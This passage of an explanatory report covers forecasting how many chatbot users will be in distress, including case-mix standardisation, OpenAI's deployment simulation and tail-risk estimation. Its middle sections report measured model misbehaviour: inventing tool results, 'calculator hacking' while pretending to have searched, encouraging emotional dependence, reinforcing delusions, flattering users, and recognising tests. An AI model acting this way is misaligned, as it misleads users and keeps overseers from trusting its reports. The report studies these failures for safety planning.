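| 6 | 600,000 | 80,000 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 1,200,000 | 140,000 | 0.12 |

If the developer applied the rate from month 1 to the 1.2 million users of month 12, it would expect 360,000 contacts, more than two and a half times too many. It can avoid this error by recording need according to how long each person has been a user. It should also count the work done, not what it pays for that work. Otherwise, a developer that pays a contractor a fixed fee per user could mistake a high fee for high need, much as some readers of the Medicaid figures may have done.

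Nobody appears to have measured such a backlog for a chatbot. OpenAI found that people send more messages six months after signing up, but this isn't evidence of a backlog because most messages have nothing to do with distress. OpenAI also found that, over those six months, users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, so a developer may see new kinds of need from its existing users.

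### ChatGPT's changing population

Chatterji and colleagues used first names to estimate the proportions of men and women among ChatGPT's users. About 80% of early users had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 the figure had fallen to 48%. A summary of their study, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, also reports that people increasingly used the chatbot for personal matters rather than work.

The user population has continued to change. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion and reports that people aged 35 and over send a growing share of messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. People under 35 still sent the most messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the fastest relative growth since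 July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia.

The age data cover only people who stated their age, and they count messages rather than users, so they would change if older users became more active. The data on names leave out anyone whose name is not typically masculine or feminine. Still, a shift from 80% to 48% is much too large to dismiss as a classification error.

A forecast based on early adopters would have been wrong wherever needs differ between groups. For example, suppose that in a given week 0.2% of users with feminine names ask about danger signs in pregnancy and hardly anyone else does.

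| | Early mix | Mix in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with feminine names | 20% | 52% |
| Share of all users who ask | 0.04% | 0.104% |
| People who ask, among 100 million users | 40,000 | 104,000 |
| People who ask, among 1 billion users | 400,000 | 1,040,000 |

The change in the mix of users multiplies the number of questions by 2.6, although no individual has become more likely to ask. Growth from 100 million users to 1 billion multiplies it by another ten. A developer that forecast the growth correctly but assumed the mix would stay the same would have prepared for 400,000 people and got more than a million.

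A forecast can also be too high. If young adults are more likely than older ones to have suicidal thoughts, a growing share of older users would lower the rate of conversations about suicide, while questions about chest pain or a parent's dementia would probably become more common. The developer could then need quite different safeguards even if the total number of these conversations stayed the same.

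A developer can correct for a known shift by measuring the rate in each group and weighting the rates by the mix of users it expects later. For a free chatbot with broad appeal, the general population is a sensible guess for the eventual mix. In 2022, a planner could have predicted that about half of ChatGPT's users would eventually be women, but would have had more trouble predicting that this would take less than three years.

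This correction assumes that the women who join later resemble those who joined first, which may not be true. A woman who tried ChatGPT in its first month might well have worked in technology, whereas one who joined in 2025 might have been at home with a new baby. The early data would contain few people like the second woman, and age and gender wouldn't identify them.

### Does use create need?

Existing users' needs can also grow. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of whether ChatGPT affects its users' emotional well-being.

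Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as expressions of loneliness. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used that mode.

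Emotional signs were more common among power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. Most people in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations. In 4,076 survey replies, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

This comparison can't show whether heavy use changed anyone, and it covers only English conversations. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so some of the heaviest voice users may never have seen the survey.

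### The randomised trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a version of ChatGPT with a type of conversation. The three versions used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. The conversations were open-ended, about a personal topic (such as what the person was most grateful for), or about a non-personal topic (such as how history shaped technology).

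The researchers then used regression to estimate how people's final scores differed, adjusting for their starting scores. A positive number in the table means a worse outcome.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
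| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialised less with other people. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependence (−0.06). The lower dependence doesn't fit the simple idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people depend on it.

All these effects are small. The advantage of the voice versions also shrank or disappeared among people who used them for longer. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

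The finding about time has received the most attention, but time was not randomised. Participants decided how long to chat, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The results for voice are also less certain than they look. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. If a version affects people partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

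The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed anything that developed in the first few days. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot before the trial, and average use was five minutes a day, far less than the all-night sessions that worry clinicians.

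### The events of spring 2025

In March 2025, the month OpenAI published these findings, its chief executive and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI didn't release the update that flattered users until April 25, and it withdrew the update within days. The update may have made such experiences more common or more intense, but it can't have caused the ones described in the March emails.

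The safety researchers had suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues had a point about the evidence, but a reminder to take a break barely interrupts users and is easy to remove, so it needed much weaker evidence than a daily limit on use would.

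The emails and later reports show that some people had serious crises while using ChatGPT heavily, but not how often this happened or how many of those people would have had a crisis anyway. A company with hundreds of millions of users would hear from many people in psychosis or mania even if its product had no effect on them.

### Distress as the cause of heavy use

People who are already distressed may use chatbots more. In the Israeli survey of AI users, distress was the main predictor of who sought emotional support. Someone who can't sleep after a divorce, for example, has more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot.

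Fang and colleagues partly allowed for this by adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start. But someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and begun to chat for longer, and the trial would have recorded a link between the two. Both explanations can also be true of the same person, if loneliness leads to longer sessions, which then leave less time for friends.

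An experiment with break reminders could help show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. A developer could show the reminders to a random half of its heavy users and survey both halves a few months later. If the half with reminders used the chatbot less and was less lonely than the other half, use was probably part of the cause. If that half used it less but was just as lonely or lonelier, heavy use may have been a symptom of loneliness, or even a comfort. Nobody in the experiment would receive anything riskier than the ordinary product.

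The April update offers another test. If signs of delusion jumped when the update began and subsided when it was withdrawn, a change in who was using ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation, because the user population can hardly have changed in a few days. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of these signs before, during and after the update. Such a comparison would be more informative about impulsive decisions than about dependence, which probably takes longer to develop.

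Models have also changed since these studies. The MIT lab that worked with OpenAI later found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Transluce's tests in August 2026 showed that the newest models reinforced delusions far less often than older ones. A developer that uses harm rates from early 2025 may therefore overestimate how much need a current model creates. But these tests used simulated users, so they can't show whether months of use make real people lonelier.

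A developer has good reason to expect a small group of heavy users with great needs, but it has much weaker evidence about how much of that need its product caused. It can plan reviewers and referrals for this group without knowing how much the product contributed, but it needs to know that to decide whether to limit how long people use the product.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer admits users in waves and uses what it learns from each wave to prepare for the next. Suppose a developer opens a chatbot to one wave each in January, February and March, and records the contacts per user.

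| | First month of use | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Joined in February | 0.36 | 0.12 | |
| Joined in March | 0.42 | | |

Each wave's need falls by two-thirds after its first month, as it would with a backlog. Each wave also starts higher than the one before, which suggests the population is shifting. If use created need, the figures in a row would tend to rise with time. They would also rise if people with little need left, as may have happened in Medicaid, so the developer has to track who leaves.

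A product change could also affect the figures. An update in March would reach the January wave in its third month and the March wave in its first. The January wave stayed at 0.10, so an update is unlikely to explain the high figure of 0.42, unless it affected only new users or a falling backlog happened to hide its effect.

Even a small first stage of release can show a developer what to study. When OpenAI gave outside testers early access to its voice mode, they thanked the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new mode prompted the company's first study of emotional effects. The testers' remarks were a useful warning, but there were too few testers to estimate how common such reactions would be among users.

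Staged release has a weakness because its first stages consist of early adopters. In the example, the average for the first month is 0.36, but the April wave may well exceed 0.42. A larger first stage reduces random error but doesn't make the mix of users more typical. Most early ChatGPT users were men, so even a survey of a million of them would have reached mostly men.

A developer can reduce the problem by inviting people at random from a broad population and sending extra invitations to groups that are slow to join, such as older people and those who don't speak English. It can also launch the service in several languages. Even if invited, some people will only try a chatbot after a friend recommends it or it appears on their phone.

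Each stage also has to last long enough for its results to influence the next one. The Medicaid expansion resembled a staged release, since states joined at different times and set new rates each year. But according to CBPP, states knew too little about what had happened in 2014 when they set their rates for 2015, so they probably repeated the same mistake. An AI developer that opens a new stage every two weeks could also repeat its mistakes, and a dependence that takes six months to develop would appear too late to influence the next stage.

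## Whether test results hold for a different mix of users

A chatbot's failure rate can change between a test and a launch, or between two stages of a release, even if the model stays the same. Suppose it gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations with ordinary users, 2% with distressed users and 10% with users in crisis. The developer tests it on early adopters and then releases it to the public.

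| | Failure rate | Share of conversations in the test | Failures per 100,000 | Share after launch | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 99% | 99 | 95% | 95 |
| Distressed | 2% | 0.9% | 18 | 4% | 80 |
| Crisis | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| All | | 100% | 127 | 100% | 275 |

The overall rate rises from 0.127% to 0.275%. The model treats each group as before, but more of its conversations are now with people it fails more often. This is a case-mix shift, which means that the mix of cases differs between the population where a developer tests a system and the population that uses it.

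Ordinary users accounted for 78% of the failures in the test but only 35% of those after launch, so engineers fixing the most common failures in the test would have worked mostly on ordinary conversations.

### Standardising a failure rate

Direct standardisation removes the effect of the mix from a comparison. The developer picks one mix as the standard and calculates what each overall rate would be with that mix:

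standardised rate = the sum over all groups of (share in the standard mix × failure rate of the group)

Demographers use this method to compare death rates between countries with young and old populations.

Suppose the developer releases a new model just as the public starts using the system, and the new model fails 20% less often in every group (0.08%, 1.6% and 8%). Its overall failure rate with the public's mix is 0.22%. The old model's rate with early adopters was 0.127%, so the new model looks 73% worse. The new model's rate standardised to the early adopters' mix is 0.102%, which is 20% lower than the old model's.

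The developer can also split the rise from 0.127% to 0.22% into a part due to mix and a part due to the model's behaviour. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual method in 1955:

part due to mix = the sum of (change in share × average of the old and new failure rates)

part due to behaviour = the sum of (change in failure rate × average of the old and new shares)

| Change in failures per 100,000 conversations | Due to mix | Due to behaviour |
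|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −3.6 | −19.4 |
| Distressed | +55.8 | −9.8 |
| Crisis | +81.0 | −11.0 |
| All | +133.2 | −40.2 |

The two parts add up to the total rise of 93 per 100,000. The formulas use averages because the improvement reduces failures by 25 per 100,000 with the early adopters' mix and by 55 with the public's, and there is no better reason to use one mix than the other.

Both methods need a reliable failure rate for each group, which is hard to get for small groups. A test of 10,000 conversations with the early adopters' mix includes only ten with people in crisis, and the model has a 35% chance of failing in none of them. The developer would then estimate the crisis failure rate as zero and expect 175 failures per 100,000 conversations after launch instead of 275. With a separate test of 1,000 crisis conversations, the developer could estimate that rate to within about two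 percentage points.

When users don't fall into neat groups, the developer can weight each test conversation by how common its type is in the target population relative to the test. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for clinical prediction models, where the weight is called a density ratio. In the example, an ordinary conversation would get a weight of 0.96, a distressed one 4.4 and a crisis one 10. Large weights make the result more sensitive to chance, because a single unusual crisis conversation counts ten times. The method also needs data on the target population, and before launch a developer would have to use a forecast instead.

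### Calibration and discrimination

Reweighting assumes that each group's rate stays the same in the new population. Medical researchers face a similar problem with models that predict who is ill or will become ill, and they judge such models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't, as measured by sensitivity and specificity. Calibration is how well its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 people a 10% risk, about 100 of them will have the outcome.

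According to van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2025), a shift in case mix tends to change either a model's discrimination or its calibration, but not both. Which one changes depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes. A model might use age and cholesterol to predict a heart attack in the next ten years. A specialist clinic sees more people with high cholesterol than a family doctor does, but the risk for a given age and cholesterol level should be the same in both places. The model therefore stays calibrated, but its discrimination changes.

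Suppose a model correctly assigns some users a 20% risk of a crisis next month and everyone else a 1% risk, and the developer flags everyone in the 20% group. If that group makes up 10% of users, the flagged users include 69% of the people who go on to have a crisis. If it makes up only 1% of users, they include just 17%, even though the probabilities are as accurate as before, because most crises now happen among the many low-risk users.

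Diagnosis usually means working back from effects to a cause, as when a doctor infers a stroke from a brain scan. A stroke looks much the same on a scan in any hospital, so sensitivity and specificity should be similar across hospitals. But the probability that a patient with a given scan result has had a stroke should vary, because it depends on how common strokes are among the people scanned.

Detecting distress is closer to diagnosis, since distress affects what people write and the detector infers it from their words. A developer should therefore expect a detector's probabilities to be wrong when it is used on a new population. Suppose a detector trained on conversations of which 10% came from people in crisis gives a message a 50% chance of coming from someone in crisis. If 0.15% of the new users are in crisis, the correct probability for the same message is about 1.3%.

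The developer can make this correction without retraining the detector. For each message, the developer multiplies the detector's odds of crisis by the odds in the new population (about 1 to 666) and divides by the odds in the training data (1 to 9). A message that the detector gave even odds then has odds of about 1 to 74.

Real detectors don't fit the theory perfectly. As van Amsterdam acknowledges, reviews of diagnostic tests have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common a disease is. One likely reason is that the severity of cases also varies. For example, a detector trained on data from a crisis line, where people say plainly what is wrong, may miss many users who only hint at it. A detector that also uses age or past crises mixes causes with effects, so neither property is sure to hold. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a detector trained in English will work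 for users who express despair in other languages or idioms.

The evidence for the theory is also thin. The author used data from a review of heart-disease models to compare each model's original discrimination with its discrimination in later studies. The change varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But the data included only 11 diagnostic models, against 331 prognostic ones. The review also had no calibration figures, so half of the theory went untested.

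If the theory is right, a developer shouldn't be too reassured when both properties hold in a new population, because that result suggests that the two populations were much alike and the test was easy.

Failures by the chatbot itself fit the prognostic pattern, because the user's message comes first and helps to cause the reply. The failure rate for a given kind of conversation should therefore stay the same with new users, while the overall rate changes with the mix. Standardisation assumes that the rate within each group is stable in this way, so it works only if the groups are narrow enough. A group labelled "distressed" may include people who write in very different ways.

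### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid defining groups by testing the new model on a random sample of real conversations, which already reflects the mix of users. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this by having an unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

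Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven mainly involved harmful content, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm, or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing search results. After each release, the researchers ran the same graders on the model's real replies to see how accurate the forecasts had been.

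Another advantage of real conversations is that models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classed 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

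### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's older "challenging prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Only nine of the 20 categories had such a test. Across three releases, the rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the older tests did so in seven (54%).

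Thirteen changes is a small sample, and three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where those tests had found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 versus 16 correct predictions out of 27.

OpenAI reports that forecasts of the size of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If something happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

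A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this no-change forecast overall. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories. These were eight of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and only three of the nine where it changed less. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use ("no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
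|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The second row contains the 21-fold miss. Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do a calculation while pretending to have searched for something.

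The last three rows matter most for high-risk users, and in all three the "no change" forecast was more accurate than the simulation. The simulation did not predict an increase in how often the model encourages emotional dependence, but GPT-5.4 did this about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. Some of the errors are small and the behaviours are rare, so chance may explain part of the error. But a developer concerned mainly about vulnerable users has less reason to trust the method than the headline figures suggest.

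Williams and colleagues also did not make all their GPT-5.4 forecasts before launch. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the launch, and replaced it on April 20, after improving the simulation but before looking at any results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

### Errors from the simulation and errors from the traffic

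A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was collected. To separate these causes, after GPT-5.4's release the researchers ran it again on conversations its own users had started. Suppose the rates per 100,000 replies were as follows.

| | Rate |
|---|---|
| Simulation with the previous model's conversations (the forecast) | 10 |
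| Simulation with the new model's conversations | 20 |
| Real use of the new model | 16 |

The first two rows differ only in their conversations, so the change in traffic made the forecast too low by a factor of 2. The last two differ only in the environment, so the imperfect simulation made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 overall.

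In the real data, the worst error from traffic alone was only about 2.5-fold, against 21-fold overall. That is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing. But 2.5-fold is still slightly more than in the invented example, where the case-mix shift raised the failure rate 2.2-fold. The figure also comes from one product over a few months, and a developer that enters a new country or launches a version for teenagers could see a larger shift.

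Traffic also changes between releases. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers concluded that a sample of the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than the longer periods they had used.

Realistic simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because the replay has to reproduce what a website or a file contained at the time. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. When that model had no special help, a judge shown both the imitation and the real version picked the imitation as real 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the model had the original conversation, the code and a record of past tool results.

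OpenAI has kept using the method, but its later forecasts are hard to check. In its GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5 times from the environment alone. It also said it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### The users left out

The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, OpenAI's own employees, other companies' apps that run on its models, and every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore exclude someone who uploads a worrying scan or a threatening letter, as well as the users of a companion app built on GPT-5.4.

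Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against the same restricted part of ChatGPT's traffic, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the people left out. If the excluded conversations made up a fifth of the total and went wrong three times as often as the rest, the true overall failure rate would be 40% higher than the measured one, even if the forecasts scored perfectly on the check.

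### Borrowed conversations

The researchers tested WildChat as a substitute for developers who have no conversations of their own. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to have their chats published. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply.

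Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result for chats that were two or three years old and came from volunteers.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to spot dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

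But the researchers checked WildChat only against ChatGPT, and WildChat's conversations came from people using ChatGPT's own models. The developer of a study assistant or a companion app can't assume WildChat would do as well for their product.

### A forecast for a given population

Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave, but not who will use it. If the sample contains few teenagers, the forecast applies to a service with few teenage users, even if many teenagers use the model after launch.

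OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol when the company replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI warned that this was evidence about use inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety outside it, because internal and external traffic differ. An engineer at OpenAI probably gives an agent different jobs and wider access than a small shop owner does.

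A developer could combine the two kinds of forecast, although nobody appears to have tried this. The developer would replay conversations from each case-mix group separately, with extra ones from the small groups, and then standardise the results to the mix it expects after launch. It could repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes and plan for the range of results. In the invented example, the range would be 127 to 275 failures per 100,000 conversations.

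This still wouldn't cover requests that nobody could make before. For example, if a new model can place phone calls, old conversations won't include users asking it to call an estranged daughter.

### How different users react to the same refusal

OpenAI's simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show what users do next, which may depend on who they are as well. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often people stop writing after a chatbot refuses a request.

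Users of a model called Koala-13b who got a refusal were only about 3 percentage points less likely to write back than users who got an answer, after adjustment for what they had asked, and that difference could have been due to chance. The unadjusted difference was 21 points, but it is misleading because chatbots mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make those requests are less likely to continue whatever the answer.

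To make the adjustment, Kireyev used the randomness in chatbots' replies. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so chance partly decides who gets a refusal. Kireyev applied this idea to past conversations with 15 models and estimated how much a refusal reduced the chance that people wrote back after the first reply.

The same version of GPT-4o appeared in two samples from the same website. In a sample of general traffic, a refusal reduced the share of people who wrote back by 7.6 percentage points. In a sample chosen to contain more risky requests, the reduction was 2.9 points. A developer that measured the effect in one group and applied it to the other would overestimate or underestimate it by a factor of about 2.6.

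Both figures cover only requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, so even the general sample doesn't represent people with ordinary requests, such as asking for recipes. The estimates for the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with reductions of 1.0 points in general traffic and 4.9 in the riskier sample, though both could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the effect of a refusal can differ between groups, but not that riskier users always mind refusals less.

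A reply after a refusal doesn't always mean the user is satisfied. Among people in the riskier sample who had used GPT-3.5, 78% of the nonblank messages sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. WildChat and the other source of conversations also attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev advises companies to measure the effect on their own users.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

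Some failures are so rare that a sample of ordinary conversations will probably contain none. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

One remedy, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions, is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a filter that takes little compute picks out the riskiest 1% of messages, and the failure happens once in 100,000 of those and never elsewhere. A million messages drawn from that 1% should contain about ten failures. Multiplying this rate by 1% gives an overall rate of one in 10 million. That estimate would be too low if the failure also happened in the other 99%, and the filter may overlook a kind of message that nobody thought of as risky.

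The same request can also get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them got at least one harmful reply when the model answered each one 10,000 times.

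Sampling every request 10,000 times is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, collected replies from this unsafe version, and gave each one a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the ordinary model ÷ its probability from the unsafe version

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of all replies. Suppose the ordinary model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the ordinary model, the developer would most likely see no failures.

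In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to give about the same answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. The researchers tried it only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering.

They also found that wording matters. The chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 19%. Two populations that want the same things but phrase them differently could therefore get very different failure rates, and case-mix groups based on need would not explain the difference.

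A developer can use estimates for individual requests to forecast the worst one it will meet. If a share s of requests each have a failure rate above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one of them among n new requests is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

If one request in a million is of this kind, a service that receives a million requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one. When such requests are too rare to count directly, statisticians use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the highest values in a sample to higher ones.

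Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so both parts had the same mix of requests. The test doesn't show how well the method would work for a service whose users differ from the people in the sample.

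## From forecast need to safeguards and staff

Once a developer has forecast how many users will need help, it has to decide what help each will get. It can train the model to answer well, change the product's default settings, refer users to outside help, contact someone they trust, or have staff read the conversation. The table matches these responses to the five levels of urgency proposed in the section on acuity. No developer appears to have tested this matching.

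| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 1. Emergency in progress | Emergency number in the model's next reply, trusted person alerted, staff review at once |
| 2. Intent to act soon | Crisis line, offer to alert a trusted person, staff review within minutes |
| 3. Suicidal thoughts without a plan, or a growing delusion | Safer default settings, referral, staff review if the next few days bring no improvement |
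| 4. Distress without danger | Trained model behaviour |
| 5. None of these | Ordinary answer |

Level 1 emergencies, the most severe, cannot wait in even a short queue for a reviewer, so the model's own reply matters most in these cases and in the mildest ones.

Safeguards trained into the model add almost no cost per conversation and work at any hour. In October 2025, OpenAI said that changes to ChatGPT had cut the number of responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80% since August, according to Platformer. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT over talking to people, the model should now thank them and gently affirm the value of human company.

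OpenAI later reported that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. To use such figures, a planner needs to know what share of responses was safe before the improvement. If 60% were safe before a 39% improvement, about 17% are still unsafe, but if 70% were safe, fewer than 3% are still unsafe.

That improvement came from a changed default. ChatGPT can now draw on short summaries of safety-related context, which could help with someone like the student recovering from anorexia who mentioned the illness only once, months ago. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. MyJoyOnline reports that ChatGPT also moves sensitive conversations to safer models. If it moves one by mistake, the user loses little.

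Referral also takes little effort, but it only helps if the user acts on it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, the company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that the chatbot had also encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. Both statements can be true. A developer that counts referrals learns how often its model gave out a phone number, but not whether anyone called it. If repeated referrals have had no effect, relying on another is a poor plan.

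Contacting a trusted person avoids this problem, but only for users who have named someone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone that secretive might never have set up an alert. Alerts can also fail, as parental alerts often did when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them.

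### Stepped and stratified care

Health services have two main ways to decide who gets the expensive treatment. In stepped care, nearly everyone starts with a light treatment, and those who don't improve move up to a more intensive one. In stratified care, a clinician assigns each person to a light or an intensive treatment at the start, based on how severe or complex the case looks.

*Impact of a progressive stepped care approach* (Boyd, Baker and Reilly, 2019) compared stratified and stepped care in a talking-therapies service in north-east England with about 90 therapists. The service began with stratified care. By the end of its first year, it had unacceptably long waits for high-intensity therapy and unused capacity for low-intensity treatment such as guided self-help. During the second year, it decided to start most patients on low-intensity treatment.

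The researchers had records of 16,723 patients over four years. Their main comparison used 3,932 patients from the second year to represent stratified care and 4,646 from the fourth to represent stepped care, 8,578 in all. They left out the first year because its data were poor and the third because the service was switching from stratified to stepped care. The average session numbers in the table are calculated from the study's figures for each route.

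| | Stratified | Stepped |
|---|---|---|
| Low-intensity treatment only | 58.7% | 64.2% |
| High-intensity treatment only | 27.3% | 10.8% |
| Moved up | 12.3% | 23.4% |
| Moved down | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Average sessions per patient | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Recovered | 40% | 49% |

After adjustment for age, employment, starting symptoms and other factors, the odds of recovery were 1.53 times as high under stepped care. Boyd and colleagues describe this as patients being 1.5 times more likely to recover, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. A rise from 40% to 49% makes recovery about 1.2 times as likely.

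Patients with severe depression also did better under stepped care, with an odds ratio of 1.61. This is the most surprising result, since stratified care is meant largely to help them.

Stepped care saved less specialist time than a planner might hope. The share of patients who had any high-intensity treatment fell only from 41% to 36%, because many who started on the lighter treatment later moved up. Patients also had about 8% more sessions on average, though more of them were the cheaper kind.

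### How far to trust the comparison

The study compares two years, so anything else that changed between them, such as the service getting better at its work, could explain the result. Boyd and colleagues reply that the service was losing about 15% of its workforce capacity a year to leave, departures and slow recruitment, and had to rely on more trainees. That makes a general improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

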